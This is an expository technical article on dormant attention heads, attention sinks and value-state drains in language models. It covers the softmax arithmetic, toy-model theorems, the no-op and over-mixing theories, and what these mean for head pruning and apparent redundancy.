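# Dormant Attention Heads, Sink Tokens and Apparent Redundancy in Language Models

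## What a dormant attention head is and why it can look redundant

Large language models such as GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer consists of stacked layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head is *dormant* on a given token when it adds almost nothing to the model's computation there, and *active* when it adds something substantial. A dormant head usually puts nearly all of its attention on the first token of the text, or on a separator or full stop, whatever the text is about.

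Since 2019, researchers have also reported that they can delete many heads from a trained transformer with little measured loss in performance. One explanation is that heads duplicate each other's work, so the remaining heads compensate for the deleted ones. Another is that the deleted heads were dormant on the test texts but might have mattered on others. The difference is important when shrinking a model, because a dormant head, unlike a duplicated one, is safe to delete only if the model never processes text where that head matters.

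### What one head computes

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each attention head reads from these vectors and adds its output back to them. So does each feed-forward layer, the transformer's other main component, which works on one token at a time. A head that outputs the zero vector therefore leaves the residual stream unchanged.

Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector of token $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries and keys settle how much attention token $i$ pays to token $j$, and values are the content that moves:

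$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The $s_{ij}$ are the logits, the $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and the softmax turns the logits into weights. $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. Another learned matrix then maps $o_i$ to a vector the size of the residual stream. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) counts that matrix as part of the value, since the product is what reaches the residual stream, and the example below does the same.

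Every softmax weight is greater than zero and the weights for a token sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of value vectors. Suppose a head links direct objects to their verbs, and the current token is an adverb. The useful output would be zero. The head cannot output zero by lowering all its logits, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Fifty tokens with equal logits get a weight of 2% each, whether the logits are all 0 or all −7. The head would then output the average of fifty irrelevant value vectors. If each vector has norm (length) 1, the average has a norm of about 0.14 when the vectors point in unrelated directions, and up to 1 when they line up.

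The softmax lets a head send its weight to a token that contributes almost nothing. A sink token draws a lot of attention but carries little meaning, and its unusually small value vector is called a value-state drain. Suppose the sink has logit 7 and value norm 0.05, and fifty ordinary tokens have logit 0 and value norm 1. Since $e^7 \approx 1{,}097$, the sink's share is $1{,}097 / (1{,}097 + 50)$, or about 96%. The output norm is then at most $0.956 \times 0.05 + 0.044 \times 1 \approx 0.09$. If the logit of one context token rises to 10, that token takes about 95% of the weight and the head writes almost all of that token's value vector.

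| Situation | Weight on sink | Weight on the matching token | Weight on all the rest | Output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match: the head is dormant | 95.6% | none | 4.4% | at most 0.09 |
| One token's logit rises to 10: the head is active | 4.7% | 95.1% | 0.2% | about 0.95 |
| No match, and the sink is missing | none | none | 100% | up to 1 |

The sink's logit works as a threshold. A context token with logit 4 would get under 5% of the weight, one with logit 7 about 49%, and one with logit 10 about 95%, so a fairly small change in the match between query and key can activate the head. The threshold also depends on the length of the text. With 5,000 ordinary tokens at logit 0 instead of 50, the same sink would hold only 18% of the weight, and the head would no longer be dormant.

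*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) discusses a variant of the softmax that lets a head attend to nothing. It adds 1 to the denominator, which is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose key and value are both zero. With this variant, fifty tokens at logit −7 would share 4.4% of the weight, and the remaining 95.6% would go to the imaginary token and add nothing to the output, the same proportions as in the first row of the table. An ordinary softmax can imitate this variant by using a sink token whose value is close to zero.

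*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens. Its keys are also short, which alone would lower its attention logits. The first token still gets the most attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which more than makes up for their short length.

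### From "no-op" to "active-dormant"

The idea predates the current terms. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words. BERT's inputs contain a special separator token after each passage. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to separators, although two separators among 128 tokens would get only about one sixty-fourth if attention were spread evenly.

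Clark and colleagues found that separators gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. This is evidence against the idea that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, since they would then need to attend broadly over the passage. Head 10 of layer 8 picks out the verb of a direct object with 86.8% accuracy, but on words that are not nouns it mostly attends to the separator. Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to separators is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing, which a head falls back on when its function does not apply. To check this, they computed how strongly BERT's training loss responds to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, where attention to separators becomes high, the loss responded very little to changes in those weights.

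In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found the same behaviour in GPT-2 small, where the first token of the sentence received 57% of attention on average and over 97% in some heads. They called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis as uninformative. They also noted that it fits with the then-recent finding that individual heads may matter little to overall performance. The hypothesis set out below develops that idea. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the larger GPT-2 Medium, where the first token receives 52% of all attention.

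A head can attend heavily to a token and take nothing from it, which attention weights alone don't show. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it scales. In BERT, short vectors mostly cancelled the separator token's large weights. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words, so separators that drew more attention tended to have shorter vectors.

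The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao and colleagues' work on long chatbot conversations, in which a model cannot keep every past token in memory. The simplest remedy is to keep only the recent ones, but with the last 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.) When they kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the four opening tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content. The opening tokens act as sinks, and Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the fact that every later token can attend to them.

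The third row of the table suggests that sink heads are not doing anything vital, despite this collapse. Dropping the sink token from the softmax shifts every quiet head's attention weight to ordinary tokens, so the head starts to write noise. Deleting a sink head replaces its output with zero, which is close to what a dormant head was already writing, so a model can depend heavily on its sink token but very little on a particular head that attends to it.

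In 2024, Guo and colleagues combined these ideas using an artificial task in which a copying rule applies only after certain trigger tokens. They showed a head that attends to the preceding token on triggers and to the sink everywhere else. They called this the active-dormant mechanism and found heads in Llama 2 7B that fit it. Their main addition is that dormancy depends on the input as well as the head, so the same head can be dormant on one kind of text and active on another. Research on the subject has grown quickly since then, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 200 studies, covering both language and image models.

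### Sink score and sink rate

Gu and colleagues turned the visual pattern into a number. For head $h$ of layer $l$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the sink score is the average attention to the first token. The sink rate of a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads is the share of heads whose score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$a_{l,h} = \frac{A_{11} + A_{21} + \dots + A_{T1}}{T}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } a_{l,h} > \epsilon}{L \times H}$$

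Here $A_{i1}$ are the head's attention weights. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and advise comparing models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens, because the rate tends to fall as texts get longer. They also admit that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. On natural text they measured sink rates of 77.0% for GPT-2 XL, 92.5% for Llama 2 7B, 97.5% for Mistral 7B and 99.0% for Llama 3 8B.

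The 99% rate is not the share of idle heads. A head with a score of 0.31 counts in full, though it places 69% of its attention elsewhere. The score is also an average over tokens, so a head that is dormant on 95 tokens out of 100 and does something important on the other five still scores about 0.95. And it covers only the first token, so a head that rests on full stops may not count at all. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model with the 99% rate. They could silence at most about 17% of its heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original.

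### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The claim that a head does nothing can be based on four different facts. The head's attention weights may show a sink pattern. The vector it adds to the residual stream may be near zero. Ablating the head (replacing its output, usually with zero) may barely change a benchmark score or the prediction loss. Or other heads may be able to take over its work.

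A head can have any one of the four properties without the next, but published definitions sometimes combine two of them. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on pruning, defines a sink head by a high score on the opening token together with near-zero sensitivity to ablation, and describes such heads as "functionally redundant". Under that definition, it is partly true by definition that removing sink heads has little effect. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites that result and older head-removal work as support for calling such heads functionally redundant.

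A head can count as a sink head and still write an output well above zero. Suppose a head has a sink score of 0.4 and puts the other 60% of its attention on one relevant token with value norm 1. It passes the 0.3 threshold but writes an output of norm 0.6. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report something like this in OLMo-2 7B. When they chose heads by attention to the first token, they could silence only 0.42% of heads before accuracy fell by more than 1%, compared with 8.34% using their best alternative. They concluded that attention patterns can look dormant while outputs are not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they had to lower the threshold to 0.077 to flag 15% of heads in the instruction-tuned version on MMLU, so many of the flagged heads were barely sinks.

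A head can also be dormant while spreading its attention over several tokens, if those tokens all have tiny values. Partly for that reason, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues prefer to judge dormancy by the norm of a head's output. Across 14 models, scoring heads by their attention to the first token identified an average of 4.61% as safe to silence, while the best of their other scores identified 12.18%.

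Removing a head can harm the model even if its average output is near zero, because the average can hide rare activity. In the worked example, a head that is active on one token in a hundred has an average output norm of about 0.10, compared with 0.09 for a head that is never active. If the model has to produce the answer at that one token, deleting the head does a lot of harm. Small outputs may also matter in themselves, because later layers are non-linear and small inputs can still affect them significantly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give this as a reason to test heads with small outputs by ablation.

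Removing a head can have little effect even when no other head can take over its work. Guo and colleagues found the clearest example in head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B. On Wikipedia text, the head attends to the sink token, and setting its output to zero barely changes the model's prediction loss. On code from GitHub, the head is active, and setting its output to zero increases the loss substantially. The small effect on Wikipedia is therefore not due to other heads compensating, because if they could do this head's work, they would have done so on the code.

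A head can be fully active and still look redundant, because other heads can take over its work. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, traces how the model picks out the indirect object of a sentence. Some heads copy the right name into the prediction, and others, called Backup Name Mover Heads, can stand in for them. Removing a main head with such backups can therefore seem to do little harm.

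### The hypothesis

Both kinds of head, the idle one and the one with backups, give the same reading in an ordinary ablation test: the score hardly moves. The claim under examination is that idleness accounts for most of those readings. Its steps are these:

1. Many heads in trained language models are dormant on most inputs.
2. Removing a head costs little on inputs where it is dormant, because there is little output to remove.
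3. The texts and benchmarks on which researchers measure the cost of removing heads contain few of the triggers that would make many of these heads active.
4. So many heads that appear removable do so because they were idle during the test.
5. Heads whose work others can take over make up only a small part of the removable ones.
6. Therefore measured head redundancy is largely apparent.

Step 1 has to be established by observation, and sink rates alone are not enough, for the reasons given above. Step 2 is almost arithmetic, apart from the concern about small vectors. Step 3 is easier to challenge, because it depends on the test set as much as the model and would be false on a broad enough benchmark.

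The word "largely" depends on step 5, which is the hardest step to check. A head that is idle on a benchmark may still have substitutes, since the same head can be idle on prose and replaceable on code. Text that contains the head's trigger can help distinguish the two explanations. If the head is merely idle elsewhere, removing it should hurt performance much more on that text. If it has backups, removing it should do little harm even there, unless the backups are removed too.

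The hypothesis often comes with a further claim that the share of dormant heads grows with model size, which would make larger models look more redundant than they are. This claim doesn't follow from the six steps. Dormancy could explain most of the apparent redundancy in models of every size without being more common in large ones.

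## Theory and toy models of how heads learn to default to a sink token

The hypothesis assumes that some heads are dormant on most inputs, so it needs an explanation of why training would produce them. Researchers have two main theories. In the *no-op* theory, a head defaults to a sink token because that is the easiest way to write nothing when its function does not apply. In the *over-mixing* theory, sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar as they pass through many layers. Both theories include some mathematics, and the no-op theory also includes an artificial task simple enough that researchers can analyze the whole model.

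### The Bigram-Backcopy task

Guo and colleagues designed the task so that attention is useful only after a few particular characters. The vocabulary has 64 characters, and every sequence begins with a start token. After an ordinary character, the next one is random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current character. (This is a Markov chain. The "bigram" in the task's name means a pair of adjacent tokens.) They estimated these probabilities from a small Shakespeare dataset. The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one just before the trigger, so "a r t" continues with "r".

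They trained a one-layer transformer, with one attention head and one feed-forward layer, until its predictions were close to the best possible. On triggers, the head attends to the preceding character. On ordinary characters, it attends mostly to the start token, which has the shortest value vector in the sequence, so the head writes very little. On some inputs, the head attends to an earlier trigger instead for a few ordinary characters.

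Two interventions show that the feed-forward layer and the attention head have different roles. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the feed-forward layer's output, the loss on ordinary characters rose nearly to the level of random guessing, while the loss on copying stayed well below it. When they zeroed the head's output, the copying loss rose above the level of random guessing, and the loss on ordinary characters did not change.

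This is a very pure case of step 2 of the hypothesis. The model has only one head, so no other head could take over its work, but a researcher who tested it only on ordinary characters would conclude that the head was redundant. The toy model doesn't show how many heads in real models are like this. Its triggers are also the most common characters in the data, so any sensible test would detect the damage, whereas the hypothesis requires triggers that a benchmark can miss.

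### Why the sink's logit grows while its value shrinks

Both kinds of loss were almost at their minimum after 1,000 steps, but the head's logit on the start token kept rising and the start token's value vector kept shrinking long after that. To explain this, Guo and colleagues wrote down a simplified model that starts from the state the real one reaches after about 200 steps.

In the simplified model, the feed-forward layer already outputs the correct log-probabilities, $\log p_v$, after an ordinary character $v$. If the head attends to an earlier character $k$, it raises the score of $k$ as the next character in proportion to a number $\xi_k$. Two things can still change during training. One is $\alpha_v$, the logit that character $v$ gives the start token, and the other is $\beta$, the start token's value vector, which has one entry for each character in the vocabulary. All the other logits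 for ordinary characters stay at zero. The scores for the next character are then

$$\log p_v \;+\; \frac{e^{\alpha_v}}{e^{\alpha_v}+M}\,\beta \;+\; \frac{1}{e^{\alpha_v}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k$$

where $M$ is the number of characters so far, $M_k$ is how many of them are $k$, and $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The first term is already the right answer, so the head can only do harm. The second term is what it takes from the start token. The third is the leak, meaning whatever it picks up from ordinary characters because the softmax never gives them a weight of exactly zero.

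Their Theorem 2 follows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. It has three parts.

Part (a) holds $\beta$ fixed at a vector with the same number in every entry. A vector like that has no effect on the predictions, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the final softmax unchanged. Only the leak does damage, and for large $\alpha$ the leak is proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$. Near the correct prediction, a small error in the scores raises the loss by roughly the square of the error, which here is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$. The slope of the loss has the same proportionality, so

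$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + r(t)$$

where $r(t)$ stays bounded. The sink's logit therefore grows without limit, but more and more slowly. Training for ten times as long raises it by about 1.15 and cuts the leak to about a third.

Part (b) does the reverse. It holds $\alpha$ at one common value for all ordinary characters and lets $\beta$ train. Each entry of $\beta$ then converges to

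$$\beta_k^* = c - e^{-\alpha} M_k\,\xi_k$$

where $c$ is the same for every $k$. The second piece exactly cancels the leak. When $\alpha$ is large, that piece is tiny and only the constant $c$ remains, which is close to the average of the entries $\beta$ started with. If those entries were random, averaging them leaves a vector about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ times shorter than the original. This is the value-state drain.

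The theorem predicts that the start token's value shrinks to a short, harmless vector, not necessarily zero. When Guo and colleagues trained the simplified model with a feed-forward layer that could also learn, the value went to zero only when they added an extra trainable matrix. Without it, the value settled at what they call a "non-negligible bias term".

In part (c), both quantities train together. Any state in which all ordinary characters share one sink logit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ has the form given in part (b) is a stationary point (training does not change it) and a global minimum of the loss.

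Guo and colleagues call the combined process *mutual reinforcement*. Attending to a start token with a small value is harmless, so training moves more attention to it. Once the start token receives most of the attention, anything left in its value disturbs the prediction after every ordinary character, so training removes it, which makes attending to the token even safer. The process settles when all ordinary characters give the start token large and nearly identical logits.

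The theorem proves less than this description suggests. Parts (a) and (b) each freeze one of the two quantities, so neither shows that both changes happen in joint training. Part (c) covers joint training, but its formula holds for any $\alpha$, including zero. With $\alpha = 0$, the head spreads its attention evenly, $\beta$ cancels the result, and the loss is just as low without a sink. Guo and colleagues note this and add that, in practice, trained models end up with a fairly large $\alpha$.

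A likely reason is that the theorem simplifies by treating the counts $M_k$ as the same everywhere. In actual sequences the counts vary, so the leak varies too, and a single fixed $\beta$ can't cancel it. A large $\alpha$ shrinks the leak whatever the counts are.

The theorem also leaves out the loss on triggers, which is the reason the head has useful value vectors. If the head never had to copy anything, the simplest way to stop the leak would be to shrink every $\xi_k$ to zero, which would silence the head without a sink. The theorem avoids this outcome by holding the $\xi_k$ fixed. So in the toy model, training produces a sink when the head has to be silent in most places but still needs its value vectors on triggers.

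### Changing the toy model

If the softmax is responsible, a head with some other way to output zero shouldn't develop a sink. Guo and colleagues tested this with ReLU attention, which sets negative logits to zero and keeps positive ones as they are, without forcing the weights to sum to one. The model learned both parts of the task within about 200 steps. The logits on the start token did not rise and its value did not shrink. (Other researchers have since tried related changes, such as sigmoid and gated attention, in real language models.)

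In large models, the sink token's residual-stream vector is also far longer than those of other tokens, except in the first and last layers. Guo and colleagues call this a residual-state peak. Among their toy models, only those with three or more layers had the peak. In the smallest of these, zeroing out the first layer returned the sink token's logits and value in the next attention layer to normal. The peak therefore helps to produce the sink in deeper models, even though a sink forms without it in the one-layer model. Similarly, zeroing the feed-forward part of either of the first two layers of Llama 3.1 8B removes the peak.

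The peak also depends on the training algorithm. It appeared when the model was trained with Adam, which rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does no rescaling, the peak disappeared but the attention sinks remained. A tentative explanation is that the gradient on the sink token's residual vector shrinks while keeping the same direction, and Adam turns these shrinking gradients into steps of constant size, so the vector grows linearly for as long as training lasts. The SGD result shows that a dormant head can default to a token that doesn't have an extreme residual vector.

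They also trained the one-layer model without a start token. The first character did not become the sink, and the head seemed to use triggers and delimiters instead. This fits the simplified model, where triggers already have zero value, and it means that a sink's small contribution matters more than its position at the start of the sequence.

### Does a softmax head have to form a sink?

Theorem 2 allows solutions without a sink, so it doesn't establish whether sinks are necessary or just where training tends to go. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) answers this question for a closely related task. Each sequence has one trigger, where the model must output the average of the token vectors so far, excluding the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves (Theorem 1) that as the worst-case error of a one-layer softmax model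 goes to zero, its attention to the start token at every non-trigger position gets arbitrarily close to 100%, with probability arbitrarily close to one.

The proof rules out the alternatives in turn:

1. The start token can attend only to itself, and the correct output there is zero, so its value must be almost zero. It therefore can't cancel anything.
2. An ordinary token that comes straight after it must also produce zero. Either the weight on the ordinary token is almost zero, or its value is.
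3. Suppose the values are almost zero for a substantial share of ordinary tokens. Then take two such tokens with clearly different contents and put a trigger after each. The correct outputs differ, but the head's outputs are nearly the same, because it receives almost nothing from either token.
4. The values must therefore survive, so the weights have to go. The start token is the only place left for them.

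Adding tokens to a text can only lower an existing softmax weight, so the argument for very short texts also applies to longer ones.

Step 1 rules out the exception in Theorem 2, where the start token's value cancels the leak, because the start token must also obey the task's rule. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) gives experimental support from another artificial task, in which a head must suppress its output only under certain conditions. In the runs tested, training produced a sink and never evenly spread attention with values that cancel. The paper also derives that if a head puts all its attention on one token and must write an output of norm at most $\delta$, that token's value must have norm at most $\delta$. In heads with sinks, the product of the query and key matrices has one dominant singular value, and sink tokens often have extremely large activations, but the paper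 cautions that neither sign alone proves that a head is doing nothing.

Ran-Milo's result for deeper models is much weaker. It guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In his experiments, every head in a two-layer model with two heads per layer formed a strong sink, but in a four-layer model with four heads per layer, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the start token. He also proves that one layer of ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly with no attention on the start token, and the ReLU models he trained formed no sinks. The theorems assume near-perfect accuracy on a task with an exactly zero target, which no language model faces. They do show that a single softmax layer can compute this kind of on-off function only by forming a sink.

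### Watching sinks form in real models

Guo and colleagues then looked for the same process in OLMo-7B, whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) from throughout training. They examined every 500th step up to step 10,000, steps 25,000 and 50,000, and then every 50,000th step up to 449,000. Most of the analysis uses layer 24 and one short text, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In that text, both the first token and the full stop act as sinks.

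Attention to these sink tokens, averaged over the heads of layer 24, rose quickly early in training and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. The value vectors of all tokens shrank at first, but those of the sink tokens became much smaller than the rest, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. To test the prediction that ordinary tokens all give the sink nearly the same logit, they appended 128 random tokens to the text, one at a time. The logits on the sink tokens varied far less than those on other tokens. They repeated the main measurements on 128 Wikipedia passages and found similar trends, although only the first token kept an unusually small value vector.

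The table gives their own verdicts on how well each prediction held up.

| Prediction | Theory for the toy task | Toy-task experiments | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink's logit, compared with other logits, grows as the logarithm of training time | consistent | consistent | inconclusive |
| The norm of the sink's value falls steadily | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| The norm of the sink's residual vector grows linearly | inconclusive | consistent | consistent |
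| Ordinary tokens all give the sink nearly the same logit | consistent | consistent | consistent |

The theory predicts the direction of changes better than their rate. Theorem 2's most specific prediction is that the logit grows logarithmically, and the paper marks this as inconclusive for the real model. Even in the toy model, the logit follows the logarithm only between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then grows faster, and levels off at around step 100,000.

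There are other reasons for caution about the OLMo-7B result. The test sentence is only a few tokens long, and the Wikipedia passages were cut to eight tokens, so even uniform attention would put a sizeable share on the first token and the full stops. Attention and values also changed over the same long period, but the measurements do not show that either caused the other. On the toy task, by contrast, Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax and found that neither change occurred.

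The order of events is also unclear. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) also tracked both quantities through training and proposes a one-way sequence in which the value drain comes first, then the sink, and then the head's on-off behaviour. In OLMo-7B, however, the attention was already high before much of the fall in the sink's value. Mutual reinforcement could start from either side, so it fits both orders and is hard to test by timing alone. In their survey, Su and colleagues include how attention scores and values reinforce each other during training among the open questions for the no-op theory.

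There is stronger evidence that sinks build up during training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers of a model with the Pythia-410M architecture, which is much smaller than OLMo-7B.

The theories also have to explain why the sink is usually the first token. Xiao and colleagues noted that every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that no other token can change the first token's vector through attention, and argues that these two facts together make it a natural anchor. Different architectures build the sink differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's treatment of the position encoding, and the structure of the key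 matrix. Disrupting any one of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each of the three is missing from some other models that still have sinks. Because such different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, it probably serves some purpose, which both theories try to explain.

### The over-mixing theory

Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing is harmful. In a simplified transformer that has only attention layers, with no residual connections or non-linear parts, repeated averaging shrinks the distance between the token vectors and their common mean exponentially with depth. In a real transformer, the vectors of the last tokens in a very long text can become hard to tell apart. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help prevent this, because a head that attends to a start token with a tiny value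 vector mixes almost nothing.

To measure mixing, they ask how much the final vector of token $j$ changes when the initial vector of an earlier token $i$ changes slightly. Their Theorem 3.2 puts an upper limit on this sensitivity:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } j} \bar{A}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\, \bar{A}^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

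Here $x_i^{(0)}$ is the vector of token $i$ before the first layer and $x_j^{(L)}$ is the vector of token $j$ after the last of the $L$ layers. $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. A path is a chain of tokens, one per layer, along which a change in token $i$ could travel to reach token $j$. Each $\bar{A}$ is the attention weight for one step of the path, summed over all the heads in that layer, plus an extra amount when a token passes its own vector on to the next layer through the residual connection. (The extra amount is 1 in their proof, while the statement of the theorem divides it by the number of heads.)

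In a model with one head per layer and a 50-token input, the sum limits how much a change in token 2 can affect token 50. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the sum is 0.02 for one layer and about 0.11 for two. If every token after the first instead puts 95% of its attention on the first token and spreads the remaining 5% evenly in the same way, the sum falls to 0.001 for one layer and about 0.0022 for two. The sink lowers the limit by a factor of 20 in one layer and about 50 in two, so the benefit grows with depth.

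Barbero and colleagues predict from the bound that sinks will be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They report evidence for both, including a comparison within the Llama 3.1 family. To test the effect of text length, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks were much more common in models trained on longer texts. The models reached similar losses on held-out text.

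The bound is weak evidence that models need sinks. It is an upper limit, so a large value means only that a change could spread widely. The proof also holds the attention weights fixed when the token changes, which leaves out one of the ways a change can spread.

To measure the effect directly, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a short biography of Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same. They compared the vectors at every layer for the two versions, with and without the start token. Without it, the change of word affected the other tokens' vectors much more, and the attention patterns of the heads they plotted became much smoother. They also gave the model increasingly long lists of numbers to add. The final vectors stayed much more spread out around their mean with the start token than without it, and this difference grew with the length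 of the list.

The main problem with the test is that it removes a token the model relies on. In the paper's small models, which were trained with a start token always in first place, leaving it out cut the share of sink heads from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Gemma 7B may be similarly broken without its start token. The test therefore shows that Gemma 7B, as trained, relies on its sink to limit mixing, but not that a model trained without sinks would over-mix. The perturbation result also comes from only one pair of texts.

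Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, tested the general premise more carefully. They worked out when spreading attention more evenly makes token vectors more alike, taking residual connections and value matrices into account. The architecture doesn't make this inevitable, because a suitable value matrix can undo the averaging. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, however, most heads did make tokens more similar as their attention became more even.

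They also point out that the over-mixing theory doesn't explain why a head would learn a sink rather than a "diagonal" pattern, in which each token attends only to itself. The diagonal pattern also prevents mixing, and it is common in trained transformers. Their explanation is that, over a wide range of settings, a sink can be produced with smaller weights than a diagonal, and training usually penalises large weights.

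### Whether the theories conflict, and whether a dormant head could go

The two theories describe much the same thing at different scales. The leak in the simplified model is attention weight on irrelevant tokens, and the over-mixing bound adds up those same weights. The no-op theory covers the damage the leak does to one head's output, while the over-mixing theory covers how such damage builds up through the layers. Barbero and colleagues treat the two as compatible. They describe a head in Gemma 7B that is active after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token as a real-world case of the Bigram-Backcopy task.

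The theories differ on what is enough to produce a sink. Guo and colleagues got sinks in a model with a single layer, where mixing cannot build up across layers. Ran-Milo also got them with one layer, on texts of only 16 tokens, so over-mixing isn't required. However, the 120-million-parameter models trained on 128-token texts did about as well as the others with almost no first-token sinks, which seems to conflict with the idea that heads with on-off functions must have a sink. Those heads may have defaulted to other tokens, such as full stops, which the measure does not count.

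The over-mixing theory explains why a head that is present should attend to a sink instead of spreading its attention, but it isn't an argument for keeping dormant heads, because a deleted head doesn't mix tokens either. In the two-layer example, deleting the heads lowers the limit from 0.0022 to zero, which is better than the sink achieves. The Gemma 7B test and the collapse in Xiao and colleagues' chatbot experiment don't count against deletion, because both experiments removed the sink token and left the heads in place. The two theories therefore imply that the model can do without a head on any input where that head is dormant.

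The theories differ on whether a head that is dormant on one input matters on others. Under the no-op theory, a sink is a sign that the head has a function. In Ran-Milo's proof and in the simplified model, the head needs a sink only because it has to keep its values for the trigger. A head with no function could shrink its values to zero and would not need a sink. If this is right, permanently deleting a sink head should do damage on some kind of text, as with the head in Llama 2 7B that is dormant on prose and active on code. The over-mixing theory does not predict this. Barbero and colleagues expect deeper models to need more inactive heads, and a head could be inactive nearly everywhere just because the model has more heads than it can safely use. Removing such a head would do little damage on any text.

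A sink pattern alone doesn't show which kind a head is. Diagonal heads don't mix tokens, so they fit the over-mixing theory, but they can still write a large vector based on the token itself, much as a feed-forward layer does. Deleting one could therefore harm the model's performance. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under conditions they checked in trained models, a head writes exactly zero on a token if and only if it attends to the sink there.

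The output of a real dormant head is close to zero but not exactly zero, and the "bias term" in the simplified model suggests how this could matter. If a head adds the same small vector to every ordinary token, later layers can come to depend on that vector, and setting the head's output to zero removes it. Replacing the output with its average on ordinary text would keep the constant vector and remove only the part of the output that varies with the input.

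## Heads in trained models that switch between idle and active

The no-op theory implies that sink heads reserve their values for particular triggers. If so, some heads in real language models should be dormant on one kind of text and active on another. Researchers have found such heads but understand only a few in detail.

### Three heads in Llama 2 7B

The best-documented case is still head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B, which is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code. Guo and colleagues took both kinds of text from RedPajama, an open recreation of the data behind the first Llama models. They plotted the head's attention on three randomly chosen samples of each kind, and the sink pattern appeared only for Wikipedia. They also measured the loss with the head's value vectors set to zero, and the results agreed with the plots.

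The experiment doesn't identify what in code activates head 25. It might be a bracket, an indent or a repeated variable name. In the Bigram-Backcopy task, the triggers were three known characters, so a researcher could predict token by token when the head would be active. For head 25, a researcher can predict this only for whole samples.

Guo and colleagues report that many other heads depend on context in a similar way. They chose head 25 because it is easy to interpret when it activates. Their appendix shows two more heads from the same layer. Head 28 is more dormant on code and more active on Wikipedia, the reverse of head 25. A test on code alone might therefore make it look redundant, as a test on Wikipedia does for head 25. Head 20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, but they saw no difference between code and Wikipedia, so whatever activates it probably occurs in both.

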